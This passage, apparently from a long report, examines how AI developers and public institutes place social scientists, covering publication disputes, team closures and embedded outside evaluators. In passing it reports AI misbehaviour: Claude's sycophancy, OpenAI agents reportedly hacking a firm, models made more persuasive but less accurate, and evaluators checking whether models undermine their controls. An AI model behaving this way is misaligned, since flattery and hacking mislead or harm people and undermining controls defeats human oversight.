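Ganguli told Field in 2025 that his job was to find "inconvenient truths" and tell the public about them. His team published the failures of Anthropic's spam detection, and McCain was surprised at how open they could be. The guidance study reported that Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships. But Anthropic could fix these faults, and the publications also showed it doing so. A harder test of its openness would be a finding that a large group of paying customers would be better off using Claude less.

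Clark's statements at the institute's launch don't guarantee that it could publish such a finding. When asked what would happen if its research made Anthropic look bad, he told Field that the founders had similar values about openness and that he and Amodei had agreed on it the week before. He may well have meant it, but a written right to publish would protect researchers even if he left or changed his mind. When Field visited in 2025, the team's work needed the company's approval.

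He also said that safety research was a "profit center" because it helps businesses trust Anthropic. This gives the company a reason to keep paying for the institute, but a much weaker reason to pay for a study that frightens customers away.

Computing power could also become a problem, because the institute has no fixed share of it. Anthropic reserves some for the main training of new models and divides the rest each week according to what seems most important. Clark didn't expect any conflicts, but without something like the genome project's fixed share, the institute's larger studies could lose out in a busy month.

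McCrory gave some evidence of independence in July 2026, when he published a long essay arguing that AI had not materially raised American unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, saw a sharp tension between the essay and Amodei's repeated warnings. McCrory kept his job after publicly disagreeing with his chief executive on the subject Amodei is best known for, so he evidently has some freedom. However, Anthropic sells AI to employers and benefits from the news that AI isn't destroying jobs. The essay would have been stronger evidence of independence if its conclusion had also been bad for Anthropic's sales.

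Anton Korinek, who leads the economists' work on very capable AI, has a different kind of protection. He is on leave from a professorship at the University of Virginia and can return to it if he falls out with the company. Rabinow's chair at Berkeley protected him similarly. The younger members of Societal Impacts who chose Anthropic over a doctorate don't have this protection.

Even researchers who can publish what they like may gradually adopt their colleagues' views, and those of Anthropic's staff are unusual. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 per cent of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then. The staff know the technology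 well and may be right, but an economist who spends every day among them could easily stop asking what would happen if they were wrong. It is a good sign that Anthropic's own economists measured and published this gap.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until he left in February 2026, was less content there than Ganguli has been. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes his farewell post, in which he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He was writing about himself and society as well as the company, and he doesn't accuse anyone of suppressing research in the passage. But it suggests that someone in a neighbouring team felt the pressures Ganguli says he never felt.

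Leicht argues in *Anthropic Against Itself* that Anthropic can no longer be a neutral authority, a policy advocate and a political renegade at once. Keeping the institute separate from the Public Policy team should make outside readers a little more willing to trust what it publishes. But both belong to the same company, and a critic who distrusts Anthropic's lobbying will probably distrust its economists too, even when their work is sound.

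### Google DeepMind

DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) set up a unit called Ethics & Society in 2017. The name suggests that the unit was separate, but it doesn't show who chose its questions, who approved its papers or whether any engineer used them. Field's articles and Anthropic's announcements don't establish what replaced the unit, or where Google DeepMind's ethicists, governance researchers and economists now work within the company.

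Field writes that Societal Impacts had no direct counterpart at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors in 2025. Those competitors presumably include Google DeepMind, but a company can employ many ethicists and economists without putting them in a team like Ganguli's. The interviews one DeepMind applicant described to Gates suggest the same preference for engineers as Anthropic's notice for the Models Research Pod, but they were for a single vacancy.

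We would need to know who manages Google DeepMind's social scientists, who funds their work and who can block a paper to tell which of the three arrangements they fit. We would also need at least one case, like Clio, in which a finding can be traced to a decision. Without this information, the company's history isn't evidence for or against any of the arrangements.

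## Reports on teams that were closed, split up or in dispute

OpenAI has left a fuller record than Google DeepMind, mostly because several of its researchers publicly explained why they were leaving. It had also made social scientists an unusually clear promise. When it announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* in February 2019, it was starting the experiments itself and wanted full-time social scientists to take them further. Its researchers had already helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, which the company described as a first step.

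It is hard to tell what came of the hiring or the meetings. Askell and Irving, who wrote the paper, both later left OpenAI. Askell went to Anthropic, and Irving has recently written about human judgement with researchers at UK AISI. The 2023 debate experiment by Michael and colleagues, the closest to the one the paper proposed, relied mostly on New York University students. OpenAI may have run trials that it never published, but the programme it described in 2019 doesn't seem to have become a lasting team.

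OpenAI's social science work also expanded into economics. The company's 2022 paper, *A research agenda for assessing the economic impacts of code generation models*, invited outside researchers to help study how Codex, a model that writes computer code, might affect workers and firms. By 2024 the company's economists belonged to a policy group called AGI Readiness.

### What happened to AGI Readiness

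OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on how well prepared the company and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a still theoretical AI that can match or surpass people at most tasks. The team's head, Miles Brundage, had a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology and had been at the company for more than six years. The team was nearly a separate unit, since it had its own head, published research and advised executives and the board.

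In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage credits the teams he led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults, and with driving the first system cards, OpenAI's descriptions of a new model's risks. Both changed how OpenAI tests and releases models, so they would count as uptake, though the credit to his teams rests on his own account.

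In October 2024 he announced that he was leaving OpenAI and that the company was splitting up his team. He gave three reasons for leaving and couldn't say which mattered most. He wanted to be less biased about a company whose staff he worked with every day. He had already told the executives and board much of what he thought they should do. He also couldn't publish on every subject he cared about, because OpenAI had become so prominent and its output went through so many kinds of review. He thought some limits were reasonable in a company and had helped write OpenAI's, but said "for me the constraints have become too much".

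Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, puts this more strongly, writing that OpenAI placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on what Brundage could say. Meyer suggests Brundage may also have left because his job had narrowed over the years and he had just lost his economists to a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage doesn't mention this as a reason. He also doesn't explain why the company split up the team, so his departure could have been the cause of the split or a result of it.

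His statement does say where the pieces went, and later reports make it possible to follow some of them:

| Part of AGI Readiness | Where it went in 2024 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Economic research | The chief economist | A team of roughly a dozen by August 2026, and still hiring |
| Some other projects | A new team called Mission Alignment | OpenAI disbanded that team early in 2026 |
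| The rest of the staff | Various other teams | Unclear |

Mission Alignment lasted about sixteen months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven members moved to other teams and its head, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that he had left OpenAI by August 2026. Any projects he took over from Brundage had therefore lost their team and then their most senior supporter in less than two years. Individual researchers may have kept some of them going. But one policy researcher who had worked on AGI readiness resigned after Brundage left, telling colleagues there no longer seemed to be a place for that kind of work at OpenAI.

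The economists did much better. They moved as a group to a senior manager whose job was economics, while the others were spread among managers with different work.

Brundage thought that policy research is better done outside a company more often than safety and security work is. This agrees with the earlier prediction for research on laws, markets and institutions. OpenAI offered his next organisation money, computing credits and early access to models, with no review before publication. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to. As written, the offer would have given him more freedom to publish than he had as an employee.

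### The dispute over economic research

In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing research on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs. At least two members of the economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham, who resigned in September 2025 and now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises Cunningham's farewell message to colleagues. He described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". The charge grew as other outlets repeated it. In Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the team is "pretty much functioning" as an advocacy arm. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, goes further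 still in the headline. A team can feel pulled between two jobs without anyone hiding the truth, and the milder version is the closest to what Cunningham reportedly wrote.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covers disruption as well as benefits. His reply is reasonable evidence that OpenAI hasn't lost interest in economics, but it doesn't settle Cunningham's complaint, because a growing team can still publish favourable findings more readily than unfavourable ones.

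Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to staff in an internal message that his view on hard subjects "is not that we shouldn't talk about them". He wrote that people expect OpenAI to "take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world as well as studying it.

If a carmaker's engineers find that its brakes fail, we want the company to repair them, not just publish a paper. But an economist might find that a model is reducing the hiring of junior staff, which the company can't repair. If executives preferred to publish a problem together with a solution, findings like that could wait for years. Kwon's quoted words don't set such a rule, and they could mean either that he wants the company to do more about bad news or that he wants it to say less.

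A blocked paper would be much better evidence than any of these statements. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies one.

Some academics outside OpenAI have made a similar complaint, accusing the company of selective research that favours its technology. Chatterji responded in an interview, reported in tportal's Croatian article *OpenAI tvrdi*, that the company's increasingly reliable data lets its economists study what actually happens and not just theories. In Delhi in February 2026, he told The Indian Express (*India is poised to lead global AI adoption*) that his job was to stay close to the data, and that OpenAI would release a database called Signals on how people use AI. Good data is a better defence against a charge of poor research than against one of selective publication. Releasing the data helps more with selective publication, provided that outsiders can use it to look for unfavourable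 results themselves.

Besides publication, the economists' place in the company matters in this dispute. Gizmodo, following WIRED, reports that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is known for political damage control. A manager with that job has good reasons to care how a finding will look. OpenAI also filed *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), a report from its economists, under "Global Affairs" on its website, and listed a job on the team, *Economist*, under "Finance". Website categories don't show who approves a paper, so the reporting line is better evidence.

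The reporting line can't be the whole explanation, because Brundage found the limits on publishing too tight when the economists were only just leaving his team. Moving them back under a research manager might therefore help less than giving them a written right to publish, or letting someone outside global affairs decide disputed cases.

OpenAI has since made room for more independent economists. Mint's *OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, highlights the skill set needed* reports that Chatterji expects staff to identify important problems themselves instead of working through a fixed agenda. OpenAI also lists three professors who work on the team part-time, three visiting doctoral students and fourteen outside projects that its economists support. Like Korinek at Anthropic, the professors have university posts to return to. But the terms of access to the company's data limit how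 independent an outside project can be if it depends on that data.

Staff can also publish opinions under their own names. In *The future of the firm*, an essay published on a new OpenAI platform, Asirvatham and Mokski state that the views are theirs and not the company's. That works for an essay about the future, but publishing a damaging result from the company's own records would be a harder test.

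### Hitzig and the advertisements

The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026 over advertisements in ChatGPT, which the company began testing that day, according to Munim (2026), *AI researcher for OpenAI quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "manipulation" risks*. Anthropic later hired her to connect economic research to model training.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports that people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs. The researcher doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself, but she thinks using this material for ads would create a serious risk of manipulation, and she doesn't trust OpenAI to keep its promises about it.

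Her placement wasn't obviously the problem. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she had worked on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models during her two years there. That put her closer to product decisions than most economists get. Freedom to publish wouldn't have met her objection, because she wanted the company to act differently. That would have required someone with the power to stop the advertisements or hold OpenAI to its promises about them.

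### The ethicist who left without an announcement

Chloé Bakalar, who appears from her university posts to be a political theorist, joined OpenAI as AI ethics lead in August 2025 and left in July 2026, and the company made no announcement.

 

The news came out a month later in the Financial Times article *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. Someone familiar with her role told the newspaper that she had been the only dedicated ethicist at OpenAI and that nobody had replaced her. Her work covered ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with them, and whether machines could be conscious.

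OpenAI replied that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams build it into their models. Bakalar had recently made a similar point at a conference, saying that ethics is everyone's responsibility and that no single person should be an AI developer's moral centre. But her own job was to lead the work. If everyone is responsible and nobody leads, a question that no team sees as its own may go unanswered.

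She declined to comment, so her reasons for leaving aren't public. But her case shows that a post held by one person can disappear when that person leaves, without OpenAI having to close a team or reassign anyone.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft gave much the same explanation when it closed a larger team. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* has the fullest account, partly because the reporters obtained a recording of a staff meeting.

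The Ethics and Society team had about thirty members at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and the team helped product staff apply them. One former employee said that people would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies". The team also made a role-playing game that helped designers imagine the harm a product might do.

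In October 2022 a reorganisation cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. He refused an employee's request to reconsider, and said the team wasn't going away but "evolving", with more of its effort going into the individual product teams.

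The seven who remained found it hard to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023 they joined a video call and learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team, as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company. Microsoft said it had spent six years increasing the number of people accountable for its principles in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, reads this as a claim that the product teams now had such people of their own.

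That may be true, but people can be accountable for a principle without having the time and skill to work out what it means for a particular product. Nobody has reported what the transferred members did next, so we can't tell how much of the work moved with them.

The move may have been good for the staff who went to product groups in October. They kept their jobs, at least for a while, whereas those who stayed in the central team lost theirs five months later. A social scientist who cares about job security might reasonably prefer a product group, even if the company gets less ethics work as a result.

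The team's work included a 2022 memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written prompts. Tests had shown that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for the work of artists whose names people searched for.

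Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in its first test countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be accurate if Microsoft made other changes. In that case, it acted on the team's concerns but not on its proposed solutions.

### Google and Meta

The best-known dispute at Google was about a paper critical of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Platformer reports that in 2020, after the paper, Google fired Timnit Gebru, who led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Several more of the department's leaders, including Mitchell, left in the uproar that followed, and Google lost credibility on responsible AI.

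Gebru and Mitchell are computer scientists, so their colleagues could hardly have dismissed them as outsiders who didn't understand the models. Their team could also choose a subject that was awkward for Google, but neither advantage protected them once they wanted to publish something the company objected to. Google's case therefore resembles the dispute over OpenAI's economists more than the closure at Microsoft, where team members mostly complained about speed and lost influence.

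Meta has also broken up teams of this kind, including Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI. To learn much from those cases, we would need to know where the members went and whether product staff still used their work. One small piece of evidence is that, according to the Financial Times, Bakalar spent six years at Meta, leading its AI ethics programmes and building their principles into Instagram and Facebook. A company can therefore keep an ethics lead while closing such teams, so the number of closed teams doesn't show how much of the work remains.

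### When a company calls a closure a move

Microsoft and OpenAI both described losing a central group or post as a way to bring the work closer to the people who build things. OpenAI had earlier said the same about a team of engineers, Superalignment, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The team closed in May 2024 after less than a year. Daily Maverick (2024) reports the company's explanation that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

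Superalignment was closed even though it was a technical unit, so a separate team can be easy to close whatever its members study. Both of its leaders had resigned that week. AGI Readiness also broke up as its head left. A unit whose standing depends on one or two senior people may not outlast them, so social scientists who want a durable unit should probably worry about who would succeed its head at least as much as about its size.

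The companies' explanation could still be sincere. By Allen's reasoning, people whose work depends on constant exchange with engineers should move into technical teams. But a company that had stopped doing the work could give the same explanation.

The second can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a company moves ten full-time ethicists into ten product teams, and each new manager agrees that they can spend half their time on ethics. Deadlines then take up half of that time. The company can still truthfully say that it employs all ten and has placed ethicists throughout its products, but it now gets the ethics work of two and a half full-time people, down from ten.

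To find out which has happened, one could ask who does the work now, how much of their time is set aside for it, and whether their manager counts it towards promotion. One could also ask whether the former members still meet, because otherwise ten people in ten teams can miss a problem that affects several products. Microsoft's and OpenAI's public statements don't cover any of this.

OpenAI's economics team fared best of these teams, but some of its own researchers thought its findings had become too convenient for the company. A company has an obvious reason to keep paying for research that helps it make its case to governments. That would make the team more likely to last but less independent, though one team isn't enough evidence that this happens in general.

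### Why closures dominate the evidence

All of these cases became public because someone noticed a loss, which may make separate units look worse than they are. Reporters can easily cover the closure of a team, which has a name, a head and a closing date, but they have very little to write about when an embedded psychologist leaves and the manager hires another engineer instead.

The effect can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 social scientists work in twenty separate units of five and another 100 hold embedded posts. In one year, companies close two of the units and end twenty of the embedded posts, so 10 per cent of the researchers in units lose their places, compared with 20 per cent of the embedded researchers. If reporters cover every closed unit but only one in twenty of the lost embedded posts, they will write two stories about units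 and one about an embedded post. Anyone relying on the news would conclude that units are riskier, even though the embedded researchers were twice as likely to lose their places.

Bakalar's departure nearly went unreported, even though she had the title of ethics lead. It was reported while journalists were watching OpenAI unusually closely. Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, places it in a series of senior departures before a planned share sale and soon after the company confirmed that its AI agents had hacked another firm. A junior researcher who left in a quieter month would probably have attracted no attention.

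A group can also shrink a great deal as people leave one at a time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about thirty people there had worked on the safety of AGI and only about sixteen remained. He didn't think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "individually giving up". His figures come from memory and mostly concern technical staff, but a count like this includes departures that a list of closed teams would miss.

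News coverage also over-represents people who speak publicly. Brundage and Hitzig wrote public essays, while the second economist to leave in 2025 is anonymous in the reports. As in the interview studies, confidentiality agreements probably keep some people out. Companies usually reply with a sentence or two from a spokesperson, so the reports include less of their reasoning than they might if managers could explain a decision at length. A team that quietly grows, as OpenAI's economics team did, gets less coverage than one that closes.

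News reports are therefore good evidence that a particular event happened, such as Microsoft closing a team soon after saying it wouldn't, but not of how often such events happen. A laboratory can't use them to decide whether to hire its next psychologist into a unit or a technical team. To decide that, it would need staff lists from several organisations over several years, including the posts that ended without anyone resigning in protest. Developers already have these lists and could publish, without naming anyone, how many social scientists they employ in each arrangement and how many of the previous year's posts still exist.

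## Public institutes and projects shared with outside researchers

A social scientist employed outside the AI industry keeps her job when a developer closes a team or dislikes a paper. But the developer has the models and the records of how people use them, so she may need its help to study either. Public institutes, universities and non-profits have tried several ways of getting that help without their researchers becoming company employees.

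### Where UK AISI puts its psychologists

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government and does its own research. In February 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, its chair, Hogarth (2024), announced two new research directors in *AI Safety Institute*. They were Geoffrey Irving, who had led a team at Google DeepMind, and Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist who came to lead the work on societal impacts. The institute therefore had someone who studies human minds as a research director from early on, when it had just taken on 23 technical researchers.

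Several teams at the UK AI Security Institute now do research on people. The institute says its Human Influence team has studied whether people want AI to be more human-like and whether chatbots inform or mislead voters. In April 2026 the team reported that the way people phrase their messages affects how sycophantic a model is. Another team, Societal Resilience, works on visible harms, such as chatbots that have pushed young people towards self-harm, and on harms that are only starting to appear. The institute gives the example of critical infrastructure operators who rely on an AI's wrong answer.

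The institute seems to use more than one arrangement. Voudouris, the cognitive scientist on the Alignment Team, is either embedded or part of a joint team, depending on who chooses the research questions. Human Influence looks more like a separate unit that can call on engineers. Team names and job titles don't show who manages whom, or whether Human Influence and Societal Resilience still report to Summerfield.

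Summerfield has also kept his chair at Oxford (Academy of Social Sciences, *How does AI influence humans and impact democracy?*). This gives him the same protection that Korinek has at Anthropic.

### Persuasion experiments with Oxford

The institute's research on persuasion is a good example of work needing both kinds of staff. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. People often worry about larger models, or about models that tailor arguments to what they know about someone.

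Both mattered less than post-training (further training that shapes how a model behaves) and prompting (the instructions a model gets before a conversation). Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and prompting by up to 27 per cent. If a model normally moved people a hypothetical 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51 per cent increase would raise that to about 12.

The methods worked by getting models to use more of the information they can quickly retrieve. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

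The researchers came from UK AISI, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT, and Summerfield and Hackenburg each belonged to both the institute and Oxford. Their affiliations don't show who did which job, but the study fairly clearly needed both social science and engineering. Social scientists know how to choose the issues, set up a fair comparison and measure a change of opinion, while engineers know how to retrain a model to persuade and keep 19 models running for tens of thousands of people. The institute could bring these skills together and had the money and staff for a study on this scale.

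Social scientists working alone could have compared chatbots already on sale and tried different prompts, but they would have struggled to test post-training, which turned out to have the largest effect. That gap has narrowed, because a political scientist who programs well can now retrain a small open model. Engineers working alone could have trained the models but might have measured opinion badly, which is the risk Irving and Askell had in mind in 2019.

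The next study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and co-authors, 2026), compared AI with expert human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experts included professional canvassers, debaters from the world championships, and the winners of a four-round tournament that the researchers had organised. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts picked their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

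The researchers then limited the AI to human reply speed and message length. Under those limits, coached experts could match it. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from how much information it can deliver in a short time, rather than from special skill with words.

The results also matter for debate as a training method. If persuasive models tend to be less accurate, a judge who rewards the more convincing answer may reward a false one. But participants in these experiments heard from one persuader at a time, which is closer to the consultancy condition than to debate.

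*Science* published the 2025 study that December, which is a good sign of its quality but little indication of whether developers act on its findings. A public institute can show that a training method makes models more persuasive and less accurate, but the developer decides whether to use that method.

### Meta's election studies and "independence by permission"

In 2020 Meta let a group of university researchers study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the American presidential election. Some participants deactivated their accounts, and others saw posts in date order rather than ranked by Meta's algorithm. The partners planned 17 papers, and journals published the first four in July 2023.

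The Meta 2020 US election research partnership had its own observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He sat in on about 350 online meetings and read emails, drafts and journal reviews. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but didn't think other projects should copy the partnership, because it offered "independence by permission from Meta."

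Much of the trouble followed from the academics' sensible decision to take no pay from Meta, which funded the study, because they expected intense scrutiny. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to raw data. Because these researchers were unpaid, they never held individual users' data. Meta's researchers ran the analyses, and the academics checked code or watched on a shared screen.

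The academics controlled the design, the choice of methods, the interpretation and how the papers presented their results. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It also wouldn't let the academics invent new features and test whether these reduced polarisation.

The outside researchers also depended on Meta to tell them what was possible. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible and that another paper in the project was using some. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. An embedded social scientist would have had a better idea of what to ask for.

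Meta could also influence the project through the order of the papers. Its researchers suggested finishing the platform experiments first, and told Wagner that these were the least likely to show large effects. Those experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the academics had their own good reasons to agree. But the first headlines were mostly favourable to Facebook, and a paper led by an assistant professor who needed it for tenure had to wait.

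Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, presented the findings as more evidence that Facebook's main features don't by themselves polarise people. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Meta had wanted to release his statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Joshua Tucker and Talia Stroud, who led the academics, protested. The academics had hired their own public relations firm, which most university researchers couldn't afford.

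In August 2023, Wagner didn't expect the studies to lead directly to major changes to the platform before the 2024 election. The papers had taken too long, and the project's rules had kept the results from Meta staff outside the research team until shortly before publication. This protected the findings from interference by executives, but it also kept them from the people who could have acted on them. Clio's findings, by contrast, reached Anthropic's safeguards staff directly, but the team that produced them needed the company's approval for its work.

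### Public rules, emotional use and released data

In some projects, the company keeps control of the model but outsiders contribute something it lacks. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to have about 1,000 Americans help set rules for a chatbot. Few outside researchers in other projects have had a say in the content of such rules. Anthropic still controlled Claude's training, so it decided whether any rule lasted. The project also affected staffing, since Saffron Huang, who co-founded the non-profit, later joined Anthropic's Societal Impacts team. There she had colleagues who could train and test models, but her employer had a stake in her findings.

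OpenAI's 2025 study with the MIT Media Lab examined emotional use of ChatGPT. A university can recruit volunteers and follow them, but it can't see how millions of people use ChatGPT outside an experiment unless OpenAI shares what its records show.

UK AISI has studied a similar subject by recruiting people itself. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes her team's research with nearly 100,000 participants in total. In studies that followed people over time, some began to seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and models whose replies showed moderate interest in a relationship created the strongest attachment. Emotional conversations had no lasting benefit for well-being. Gausen argues that training on what people prefer in the moment may favour features that harm them later. A developer's own staff could reach the same conclusion, but they might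 find it harder to publish because it criticises how their employer trains its product.

A company can also release data and let outsiders choose their own questions. Anthropic has done this with some of the data behind its Economic Index, and OpenAI has promised something similar with Signals. An economist with a public data set can publish an unwelcome result without anyone's approval, but she depends on the company's choice of what to count. If the data show only how many conversations fell under each kind of task, she can't read the conversations to check whether the labels were right. Such a release would fail one of Wagner's tests of independence, which is access to the raw data, though the company has a good reason to withhold people's private conversations.

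### An economist at METR

After the dispute over OpenAI's economic research, Tom Cunningham went to METR, which employs him as technical staff, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. He has a doctorate in economics and works on measuring AI's abilities and modelling AI that speeds up AI research. This looks like an embedded post, but in an organisation that doesn't sell AI. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models.

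In September 2026 he and eight co-authors, seven of them at universities, published a theoretical paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). It examines whether better AI could speed up AI research enough to keep the process going by itself. The paper describes feedback loops whose strength depends on the product of the elasticities around them. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another.

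As an invented example, suppose that 10 per cent more capable AI speeds up research by 5 per cent, and that 10 per cent faster research makes the next model 8 per cent more capable. The product of these elasticities, 0.5 and 0.8, is 0.4, so a first gain of 10 per cent leads to another of about 4 per cent, then 1.6 per cent, and the gains shrink towards zero after totalling about 17 per cent. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the one before.

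Cunningham and his university co-authors roughly estimate that the loops are getting stronger but can't yet sustain themselves. They also distinguish AI that improves only at research benchmarks from AI that improves at economically useful work in general, a distinction that engineers who work on benchmarks every day could easily overlook. The co-authors could also check Cunningham's reasoning.

METR then spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff used benchmark scores, data on computing power and staffing, employee surveys and roughly 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

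Parts of this study were effectively social research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate is compatible with only twice the progress, since other things may limit progress, but people are also poor at guessing how long a task would have taken without help. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and lack of detail in its questions, all of which a survey researcher could have pointed out before the survey was sent.

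METR was free to share its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. This is a fair reason, but a company with something to hide could also use it as an excuse.

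METR was free to disagree with Anthropic and did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside readers therefore get METR's own conclusions, but often cannot check the evidence behind them.

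### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies call the evaluators "embedded", although another organisation employs them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly.

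A company's right to block a report may matter less than the report's subject. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's work. Anthropic could have stopped its publication altogether, but removed nothing. The company had no reason to think that review would help a competitor build a better model.

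Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards with funding from Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture therefore doesn't seem to meet a condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than a hundred people. The letter asks companies not to use evaluators with which they have other significant business.

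OpenAI named its first four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

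Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the four are good choices and that OpenAI deserves credit for starting, but agrees that they lack the access employees have (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

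These arrangements give the company and the outsiders different kinds of control:

| Project | Data | Questions | Publication | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's election studies | Meta kept the raw data | The academics, within Meta's limits | The academics, subject to privacy and legal checks | No major platform change expected before the 2024 election |
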